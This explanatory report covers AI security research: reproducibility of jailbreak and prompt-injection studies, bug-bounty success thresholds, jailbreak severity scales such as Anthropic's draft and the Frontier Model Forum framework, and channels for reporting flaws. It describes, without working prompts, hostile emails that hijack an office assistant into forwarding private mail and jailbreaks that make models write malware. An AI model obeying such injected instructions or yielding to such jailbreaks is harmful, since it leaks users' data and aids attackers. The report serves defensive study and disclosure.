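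Published descriptions are a poor substitute for code. Nguyen and colleagues' StrongREJECT-based judge gives each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and counts an average above 0.5 as a success. The thesis leaves the rescaling out of its equation. Anyone who followed the equation would average the raw ratings, so every answer that was not a refusal would score at least 1 and count as a successful attack.

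### How much the model version matters

A paper that gives only a model's general name doesn't identify which version it tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how much results can differ between versions. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 types of attack. One dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the next version did so in 16.1%. The rates for two versions of GPT-4 were much closer, at 9.6% and 8.1%.

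They also rebuilt a detector of hateful posts whose paper said only that it used GPT-4. The detector caught 82% of the hateful posts with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with a later one, and either result could count as a faithful rerun because the paper didn't specify the version. The later version applied a stricter definition of hate, so it missed more posts but raised fewer false alarms.

Results on open models can also depend on which copy was tested, because people often run compressed copies that store each of the model's numbers in fewer bits (quantization). The attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time against one publisher's 2-bit copy of CodeLlama 7B and 15.5% against that publisher's 4-bit copy, but 58.2% against another publisher's 4-bit copy. These are old models, and the gaps may differ in size on current ones. But if a report identifies the model only as "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit", readers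 can't tell whether to expect a success rate near 15.5% or 58.2%.

### What studies of published papers have found

Evertz and colleagues also checked how often researchers supply such details. They examined all 72 papers centered on language models that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Their topics include attacks on language models and the use of these models in security work, such as finding bugs. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements.

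In 53 papers (73.6%), the reviewers could not identify the exact model from the details given, and in another nine the problem affected part of the work. None of these 62 papers discussed this. Evertz and colleagues found at least one pitfall in every paper, but this problem accounts for most of that result. Recording a version number is easier than avoiding some of the other pitfalls. For example, an outsider usually cannot rule out that a commercial model saw the test questions during training.

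In 34 papers, at least part of the work applied, or probably applied, findings from the tested models to other models without enough evidence. Doing so makes an untested claim that the findings would replicate on those other models.

Studies found similar carelessness before language models became common. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. One pitfall was adjusting a system's settings on the same data used to score it, which can also inflate an attack success rate.

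Olszewski and colleagues went further and ran the code. They collected 744 machine learning papers published at the four top security conferences between 2013 and 2022, and looked for each paper's artifacts, meaning the code, data and other materials behind it. About 60% came without code. The team allowed an hour to get each of the remaining artifacts working, plus ten hours for any training, and 56% of these never ran. Fewer than one paper in five therefore had working code, which may still not reproduce the published result. The study took about eight person-years. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reuses the labels from this study and from Arp and colleagues' to test whether language models could take over some of the work.

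*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, a 2025 follow-up by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, covered 2,009 papers from four more applied conferences. Artifacts were available for 579 of them, and 35% of those ran. Only 3.9% of all the papers had an artifact that reproduced the published results to within 10%, even though the team gave full credit for reproducing part of a paper's results. Links to 56 code repositories were already dead.

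The other 96% of papers may still be correct. Most had no artifact to test, some needed special hardware, and some artifacts were tools that their makers hadn't intended for repeating an experiment. In a 2019 study cited in *Conference Submission and Review Policies*, Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers independently and fully succeeded with about two thirds. Whether the original researchers had released their code made no significant difference.

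### Replications of published jailbreaks

Published jailbreaks have held up fairly well when researchers reran them. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from their papers alone. For each attack, they chose one published result and matched its requests, target model and settings. They also matched the judge where they could, but used GPT-4o in place of human judges for three papers.

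On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the papers had reported. That average is small partly because large differences in both directions cancel out. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than ten. The differences ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

Fang and colleagues print both rates for every attack, so readers can recompute the differences. Three of the listed differences are wrong. One attack, for example, went from 97.0% to 87.5%, a drop of 9.5 points, but the table lists 6.3. Correcting all three leaves the average at 0.26 and raises the typical size of a miss from 5.7 points to 5.9. The conclusion still holds, but readers could not have confirmed that from the averages alone.

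The procedure also favoured high rates. A second agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them when a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, but not when it exceeded that rate. Six attacks received this second pass, without which the average would have been one or two points below the published rates. The attack that overshot by 20 points did so partly because the rebuilt version was better at retrying after a failure. This may make it a more useful attack, but it is a less faithful reproduction.

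Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers' text alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% as published. The code made the attacks stronger but, on average, brought them only slightly closer to the published figure. Without the code, the success rate of one attack that takes place over several messages fell by 48.6 points, while another's fell by only about five. These results seem to conflict with Raff's finding that released code made no difference, but the five attacks were not a random selection, and small details of wording and formatting may matter more for jailbreaks than for most machine learning.

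Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge, which is closer to replication. One attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on none to GPT-OSS-120B. Another had a published success rate of 94% against GPT-4. When rebuilt, it reached 88% against the same model, which supports the original claim, but 0% against GPT-5.1.

Prompt injection has had less of this scrutiny, and Shaw's audit gives some reason for caution. In that audit, a result of 62.8% fell to zero in a corrected harness. This discrepancy is larger than any in Fang and colleagues' table, although it comes from one model and one benchmark.

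### What a conference badge certifies

Some conferences have artifact evaluation committees, which test the code and data behind accepted papers. Among security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec began evaluating artifacts in 2017, USENIX Security in 2020 and CCS in 2023. Authors choose whether to take part, and Olszewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that none of the four top security conferences required them to. *Conference Submission and Review Policies* recommends that organisers ask authors for artifacts and ask reviewers to examine them, since undocumented code that does not run doesn't make a result reproducible.

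The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, defines three badges that many committees use:

- "Artifacts Available" means that the materials are online. SPLASH (2023), a programming conference, required a permanent address for them but no evaluation.
- "Artifacts Functional" means that the materials are documented, relevant and complete, and that they run with little modification.
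- "Results Reproduced" means that an independent team obtained the paper's results. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* describes the standard as reproducing the "key claims", which may not be every number in the paper.

Even the highest badge does not show that the judge was accurate or the tasks realistic. The committee works separately from the paper's reviewers and does not assess either question. It could reproduce a success rate based on searching for refusal phrases, even though that rate is a bad measure of harm. The badge also does not show whether the committee queried the model again or recomputed the result from saved outputs. An artifact that reproduces its own paper may still be hard to use for anything else. Winter, Timperley and colleagues (2022) describe reproducibility and reuse as partly overlapping aims of artifact evaluation.

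The lack of a badge is weak evidence against a paper, because many researchers never apply for one. It is also unclear how much the committees help. The 2023 study found no significant change in code availability after USENIX Security's committee started, but artifacts the committee had evaluated worked more often. In the 2025 study, artifacts evaluated by ACSAC's committee were also more likely to run, while WiSec did about as well as two conferences with no committee. Researchers with working code are probably more willing to submit it, so the committees may explain only part of the difference.

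### The 50% rule

A company that pays for reports of flaws has to decide how reliably an attack must work. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent and make it do something harmful or leak private data. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", but OpenAI's announcement sets no minimum number of attempts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, researchers may attack only their own test accounts.

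Suppose the researcher finds a similar flaw in an OpenAI agent, and one hostile email works in 7 of 10 attempts. The observed rate of 70% is above the threshold, but the true rate could be below it.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Establishes a rate above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | No |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% | Yes |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% | No |
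| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% | Yes |

An attack that works exactly half the time would succeed at least 7 times in 10 about 17% of the time, but at least 35 times in 50 only about 0.3% of the time. With n attempts, the whole Wilson interval lies above 50% if the observed rate is higher than

0.5 + 0.98/√n.

An observed rate of 70% therefore requires about 25 attempts, and a rate of 60% requires about 100. Results close to the threshold require so many attempts that demanding proof from every reporter would be unreasonable.

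A company that checks reports with only a few attempts will also make mistakes. If it tries each attack ten times and accepts any that works at least five times, it will accept 37% of attacks whose true success rate is 40% and reject 17% of those whose true success rate is 60%.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as an attempt. The simplest choice is to send the same email with the same task, in a fresh session with the mailbox restored to its original state. If she first tries 200 tasks and picks the one with the best record, part of that record will be luck. She should then run the chosen task 50 more times and report only those results. She should count failed attempts too, unless the test broke down, for instance because the email never arrived.

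#### Rare but severe failures

The threshold is practical because staff can confirm a reliable attack in a few minutes and easily tell whether a repair has worked. An attack that succeeds half the time would fail five times in a row by luck only about 3% of the time, so five straight failures after a repair suggest that it worked. If the attack succeeds 2% of the time, the company would need 149 failures in a row for similar confidence.

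But an attacker may not need a reliable attack. A hostile email that works 2% of the time would still compromise about 200 of every 10,000 users it reaches. Someone who wants one particular mailbox and can send 35 such emails has about an even chance of getting in, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices. The rule does not specify whether those 35 emails would count as one attack or 35 attempts. Under the rule, a company could also reduce a hijack's success rate from 60% to 40% and no longer owe a reward for reporting it, although the hijack would still succeed against two thirds as many users.

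A programme for severe harms can set an even stricter standard. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one universal jailbreak prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical safety. With one try at each question, a prompt would need to work about 93% of the time to have a 50% chance of getting all ten answers. This is a sensible test for universal jailbreaks, but a prompt that reliably extracted only one dangerous answer would not pass it.

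A threshold of 50% therefore suits nuisances and moderate harms better than rare disasters. A company could lower the required rate as the possible damage grows, and for severe harms accept any rate that the reporter has measured properly. If the researcher's email empties a mailbox in 3 of 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.7% to 5.7%, far below the threshold. With logs of all 150 attempts, the company could still confirm the three thefts and estimate how many users are at risk.

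## Rating how serious a flaw is

A company that wants to accept less reliable attacks when the possible damage is greater needs a way to rate the damage separately from the success rate. Suppose one jailbreak gets a coding model to help with break-ins in 95% of attempts. The jailbroken model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, but a free public tool completes 38, so the uplift is two tasks. Another jailbreak works in only 5% of attempts, but when it works, the model finds serious flaws in widely used software that no other tool can find. An attacker who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20), and one such flaw may be enough to break into thousands of companies. Most people would want the developer to fix the second jailbreak first.

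AI developers have started to write scales that would rank these two invented cases correctly. They took the idea from software security.

### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. It also depends on how badly the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system, and whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library, let strangers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written message. Rapid7's *CVE-2021-44228 (Log4Shell)* gives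 its score as 10.

CVSS works fairly well for the office assistant that forwards private mail. The attacker can reach it over the internet, needs no account and can read the whole mailbox. If the attack is simple and needs no user interaction, the score is 7.5. But the assistant follows the hostile email's instructions in only 23% of tasks, and CVSS reserves its "low complexity" value for attacks that can be expected to work repeatedly. A rater who chooses high complexity gets 5.9. The user also has to give the assistant a task before it reads the email. A rater who counts this as user interaction gets 6.5 with low complexity or 5.3 with high. The flaw could therefore be rated medium or high, depending on how the rater applies two metrics that CVSS's designers did not write with language models in mind.

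Jailbreaks fit this kind of scoring much worse. When a model writes ransomware for a user, the model's own data stays confidential and its service keeps running, because the ransomware harms other systems. A rater who enters no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability gets a score of 0, however damaging the ransomware is. The rater could count the broken safeguard as a loss of integrity, but the same entry would then apply to a model jailbroken into writing a rude poem.

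CVSS also has well-known problems with ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from summer 2026, criticises organisations for using the score to decide what to fix first, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It cites research finding that ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Two later systems are meant to address these problems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single score with a series of decisions, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA now uses it instead of CVSS to set repair priorities for federal agencies.

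### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after a reported jailbreak led to the temporary withdrawal of its model Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners working on the scale. Anthropic wants developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical).

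A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
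- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Anthropic scores capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, separately from ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter but produces work that impresses professional hackers would score high on gain and low on ease. False alarms reduce the gain. If the model reports 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those two.

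The success rate plays a small part in the severity rating. An outline of the scale that Anthropic published in June, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, gave jailbreaks a low ease score if they needed many retries and a high one if they worked on the first or second try. The jailbreak that works 5% of the time would lose points for ease but keep its high score for capability gain.

#### From four scores to one level

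The rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one. Addition suits a scale of this kind if each point stands for multiplying the risk by some factor, since adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. (Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so nobody should expect the factors to be exact.)

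Adding the scores for the four axes doesn't work when the capability gain is zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk through new capabilities, even if it is famous and works on everything. It would still earn points on the other three axes, so a well-known trick for getting beginner's hacking advice out of a chatbot could score fairly high. Under the draft, scoring therefore stops when the capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated informational.

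Raters may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One particular output is dangerous enough to need a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is considerably worse in combination with other unfixed flaws.

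The 5% jailbreak qualifies under the first of these. A ban on lowering the level also stops a developer from downgrading an embarrassing result at the last step, although the developer could still give unduly low scores on the four axes. The drawback is that a total that is too high has to stand, so staff may work on that jailbreak while a worse one waits.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with three versions of a hypothetical example in which the model does the same thing: someone jailbreaks it into finding Log4Shell. Two versions are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found the flaw. The jailbreak gives an attacker a way into a great many servers, so the capability gain is real and the rating reflects it. The third is set today, when Log4Shell is public and every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the gain is zero,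 the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell itself was still dangerous more than two years after the first fix. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied* records an EPSS score of about 0.976 for it in February 2024, which means a predicted 98% chance of exploitation in the following month. Its CVSS score was still 10. These scores are compatible with a CJS rating of zero because CVSS rates the damage an attacker could do with Log4Shell, EPSS rates the chance that somebody will try, and CJS rates how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers could do without it.

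### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In November 2026 it released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber misuse. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write it.

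The Forum's four axes each run from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of a jailbreak, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The rater adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical.

| Axis | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The jailbroken model is about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
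| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain counts for more than the other axes. Tom's Hardware reports that it acts as both a ceiling and a floor for the rest. A jailbreak with little gain is rated low however easy it is to find and use, and the rating of one with a large gain can't drop too far even if the technique is narrow or difficult. This floor would limit how far the 5% jailbreak's rating could drop, whereas under Anthropic's draft a person might have to raise its level.

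The example in Tom's Hardware is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model's version is better than what is for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still need attention, and it expects developers to handle these cases through their usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

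The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework until then. Kumari's *Explained* adds that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. A company that quotes one of the framework's ratings from that period is therefore using a draft against the Forum's advice.

### One flaw on both scales

Suppose a researcher spends an afternoon on a mid-range coding model and finds a wording that gets past its safeguards on the first or second attempt. With this wording, a beginner can get the model to either find flaws in websites or write malware, and it does both as well as it would without safeguards. The results are somewhat better than those of free tools. They would save an expert a few hours but not let them do anything new. The researcher has told only the developer.

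| Axis | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Middling, because experts gain only a little time | 3, because the model performs as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | High, because it works on two different kinds of task | 3, because the two kinds are unrelated |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | High, because it works almost at once | 3, because a beginner can do it |
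| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 or full marks, depending on the reading | 1 or 2, because it is cheap to find but nobody can look it up |

This jailbreak rates close to the top of the Forum's scale. It would probably rate lower on Anthropic's, mainly because the two organisations define the highest capability gain differently. Anthropic compares the output with what experts can do, while the Forum, according to Tom's Hardware, compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A complete bypass of a mediocre model can therefore score 3 on the Forum's scale. If the model were no better than free tools, the same bypass would fit the descriptions of both a 3 and a 0. It should presumably score 0, since the Forum doesn't intend to rate jailbreaks that offer nothing new, but it would help if the final version said so.

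Discoverability causes a different problem, because this jailbreak fits two conflicting descriptions in Anthropic's draft. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0, but one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets full marks. Full marks is the cautious choice, because if one researcher needed only an afternoon to find the wording, an attacker could find it next week. Even where a zero is justified, the rating would have to go up on the day somebody publishes the technique.

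### Which tools count as the baseline

Both scales measure uplift against whatever attackers can already use, so the baseline changes as those tools do. The argument for this is that fixing a jailbreak does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A fixed baseline would also penalise useful work. Defenders use models to find vulnerabilities in their own code, and Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find those that many widely available models can already find. Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models would not easily find. A jailbreak that gets Fable to do something Anthropic would allow anyway should not get a high rating.

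Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common practices across the industry. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) added that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Version 1.0 lets the baseline move with the technology, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028, and a rating without a date is hard to interpret. The rater should also name the tools used for comparison and, if possible, run them on the same tasks as the jailbroken model.

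Other companies' models are the hardest tools to classify. FAR.AI's ranking showed that safeguards differ widely between models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. If the baseline includes what a poorly protected model will do after an easy jailbreak, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks in every other company's models. That may accurately reflect the extra risk from each jailbreak, but it also gives every developer a reason to point to the least careful competitor and leave its own flaw unfixed.

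A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten successive jailbreaks each let attackers do 5% more than the best tool available before it, a rater could reasonably score each gain as zero. After the tenth, attackers could do 63% more than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), but no rating would have risen above informational. Developers could guard against this by also recording how many tasks from a fixed set the jailbroken model completes, since that number would keep rising.

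How serious a jailbreak is also depends on the attacker's skill. A jailbroken model that replaces a public tool only experts can operate may help experts little but everyone else a lot. Anthropic's capability axis gives most weight to help for experts. This makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but it may underrate a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners carry out ordinary ones.

### Whether raters would agree

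A common scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating. Phrases such as "significantly accelerates domain experts" leave a lot to judgement, and two careful readers could score one axis at opposite ends, as the afternoon jailbreak shows. Each CJS level is supposed to be several times as serious as the last, so even a one-level disagreement is large. The Forum could measure agreement by having several teams rate the same 20 jailbreaks independently, and then rewrite the axes on which their scores differ most.

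One way to reduce disagreement is to count things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, describes a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F).

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of test subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted, and F the average fidelity of the outputs, roughly how well they deliver what the attacker asked for. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%, which gives 6.95.

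Two people with the same test results should get nearly the same score from this formula, but it doesn't account for uplift. A jailbreak that gets every model to recite material available in any library could score 10. One that works perfectly on a single model and cannot be adapted to other subjects would score 3.65, even if it gave attackers something no other tool could. 0DIN's score is better for measuring how widely a technique works, but the other two scales are better for deciding which jailbreak to worry about.

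### Developers as their own judges

Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's ratings of its own bugs. Moving the work from Anthropic to the Forum helps a little, because competitors can object if one company rates its own flaws too leniently. But the Forum's founders are all developers, who all benefit if jailbreaks in general look minor.

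Outsiders would also struggle to check the scores. To give the Forum's top mark for capability gain, a rater has to know how the model performs without safeguards, and normally only the developer has a version without them. An outsider can compare the jailbroken model with free tools and rival models, which is enough to challenge a zero but not to confirm a 3. The developer could make the scores easier to check by publishing the unprotected model's results on a standard set of tasks, or by giving an independent tester access to it.

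The argument for the developers is that somebody has to start and they know their models best. Anthropic calls its scale an early draft, has asked academics, civil society and governments to criticise it, and runs a programme through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. These steps let outsiders contribute, but do not establish who settles a disagreement about a rating.

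Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards group to maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP was already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), then at version 0.8, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. The article's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the developers would still have a say, but so would government agencies, banks and universities.

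### Flaws that the cyber scales leave out

Neither Anthropic's scale nor the Forum's applies to most of the ways an AI system can fail. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT jailbreak that unlocked answers about hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content. A cyber scale would cover only the hacking. Someone could write similar axes for biological weapons, but the baseline would be much harder to measure. A tester can run a jailbroken model and a free hacking tool on the same 100 tasks in a day, whereas a comparable test in biology might need volunteers, a laboratory and several months.

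Capability gain is a poor measure of the office assistant's flaw too. The stranger who sends the hostile email gets somebody's private correspondence but learns nothing new about hacking, so the capability gain would be close to zero. A CVSS score is more sensible here, despite the awkward choices about complexity and user interaction.

The systems an AI assistant can access matter as much as the jailbreak technique. According to Kumari, Microsoft says companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's four axes for the same reason, because an identical jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. A developer cannot capture this difference in a single rating, because it does not know what every customer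 has connected to the model. Customers would have to adjust the rating for their own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects most of them not to, because most never did so with CVSS.

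## Where to report a flaw and on what terms

A severity rating is useful only if the report reaches someone who can fix the flaw, so the researcher has to work out what kind of flaw she has found in the office assistant, how many companies' products share it, and whether her tests broke anyone's terms of service.

### Product vulnerability, model behaviour or incident

Companies and agencies often turn away reports that fall outside their categories. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Vulnerability" has almost the same definition as "hazard", but security professionals normally use it for threats to software.

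The office assistant's flaw fits more than one category. Its cause is the model's behaviour, but any security team would recognise its result as data theft. For reporting, the result usually matters more than the cause. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack. It accepts three in its vulnerability programme and directs reports of the fourth, forbidden content, elsewhere.

| What the finder has | Who accepts the report | What to watch for |
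|---|---|---|
| A way to read data, use accounts or trigger actions without permission | The vendor's security programme, or CERT/CC for any vendor | Some programmes set a minimum success rate |
| A jailbreak that produces forbidden answers | The developer's jailbreak programme, if it has one, or 0DIN for any vendor | Many security programmes reject jailbreaks |
| Evidence that harm has already happened | The vendor, and public records such as the AI Incident Database; CISA for attacks on government or critical infrastructure | A public record does not lead to a repair by itself |
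| The same flaw in several companies' products | CERT/CC, or each company separately | One company may not warn the others |
| Sexual images of children, real or synthetic | Specialist bodies such as NCMEC in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain | Possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime |

The researcher should start with the assistant's vendor. If the vendor built the assistant on another company's model, the model's developer may need the report too. The vendor can restrict what the assistant sends, but only the developer can retrain the model to ignore hostile instructions. Longpre and Appel note that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, so the researcher may have to ask the vendor to forward her report.

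### Writing a report that the recipient can use

Longpre and Appel want every report to identify the system, give the test times, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know how the reporter accessed the model and from which country, since legal duties vary. A session identifier helps because staff can use it to find the conversation in their logs.

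The report should also state whether anyone else knows about the flaw and whether the finder plans to publish. Recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, CERT/CC's and Google's, collect it. A finder who uses any other form should add it.

The researcher's report could open like this:

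> Between 3 and 5 March, the assistant forwarded private mail to an outside address in 46 of 200 test tasks. The tests were run from Ireland on the website with default settings. An attacker only has to send the user one email. The attached files contain that email, the tasks and the logs of every run, including failed ones. Nobody outside the research team knows about the flaw.

This gives the vendor enough to reproduce the leak and judge its urgency without reading a paper. Under its terms for reporting ordinary security flaws, Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports written by AI.

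### When the flaw affects several developers

Suppose the same hostile email also works on three rival assistants. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this situation. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel say the two main gaps are legal protection for outside researchers and infrastructure for distributing their findings. Without these, many researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected developers.

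The paper makes three proposals:

- **Standard reports.** Finders would all supply the same core information, so that recipients could sort reports quickly and notice when one flaw appears in several systems.
- **Broad disclosure programmes.** Developers would accept safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security flaws. They would offer a proper reporting interface instead of an email address, let finders stay anonymous, and promise not to sue anyone who followed the rules.
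- **A coordination centre.** It would send each report to everyone who can help, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the date of publication and handle requests for more time.

A centre is useful when several systems share a flaw, because discussing the flaw is more dangerous before all of them have a fix. If one company announces that it has repaired its assistant, attackers may try the same email on the other three. The researcher could warn all four companies herself, but she may not know which other products use the same models.

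People from Google and Microsoft helped write the paper, so its proposals have some support inside large developers. Other contributors work for HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting programmes for companies and would benefit if developers opened more of them.

### FLARE-AI

In July 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, open-source software for writing one report and sending it to many recipients. They had first compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports with other organisations or coordinated with them. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems had 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that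 filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, because a long one would put people off, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on.

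The team's compromise was a form that branches. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, whether it has already caused harm, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A yes to the question about abuse material ends the normal process and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report:

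| | Someone with bad intent could use it | Malicious use is not the concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has already happened** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The office assistant's flaw would be a vulnerability, provided no real attacker has used it. The reporter then sees only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, since a model's tendency to flatter people may matter little to one user but a great deal across millions.

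People may disagree about how to classify a flaw. For example, the sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes someone who extracted part of an OpenAI model through its API. The report classifies the flaw as one that has already caused harm, although the reporter discovered it by testing.

The finished report is a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that a recipient's software can pick out the model, the type of harm and the developer without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into formats that CERT/CC and other bodies already use. If the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests its developer and any relevant agencies and databases, and the reporter chooses which of them receive the report. By default FLARE-AI stores nothing on its own server, so a cautious reporter can download the file and send it herself.

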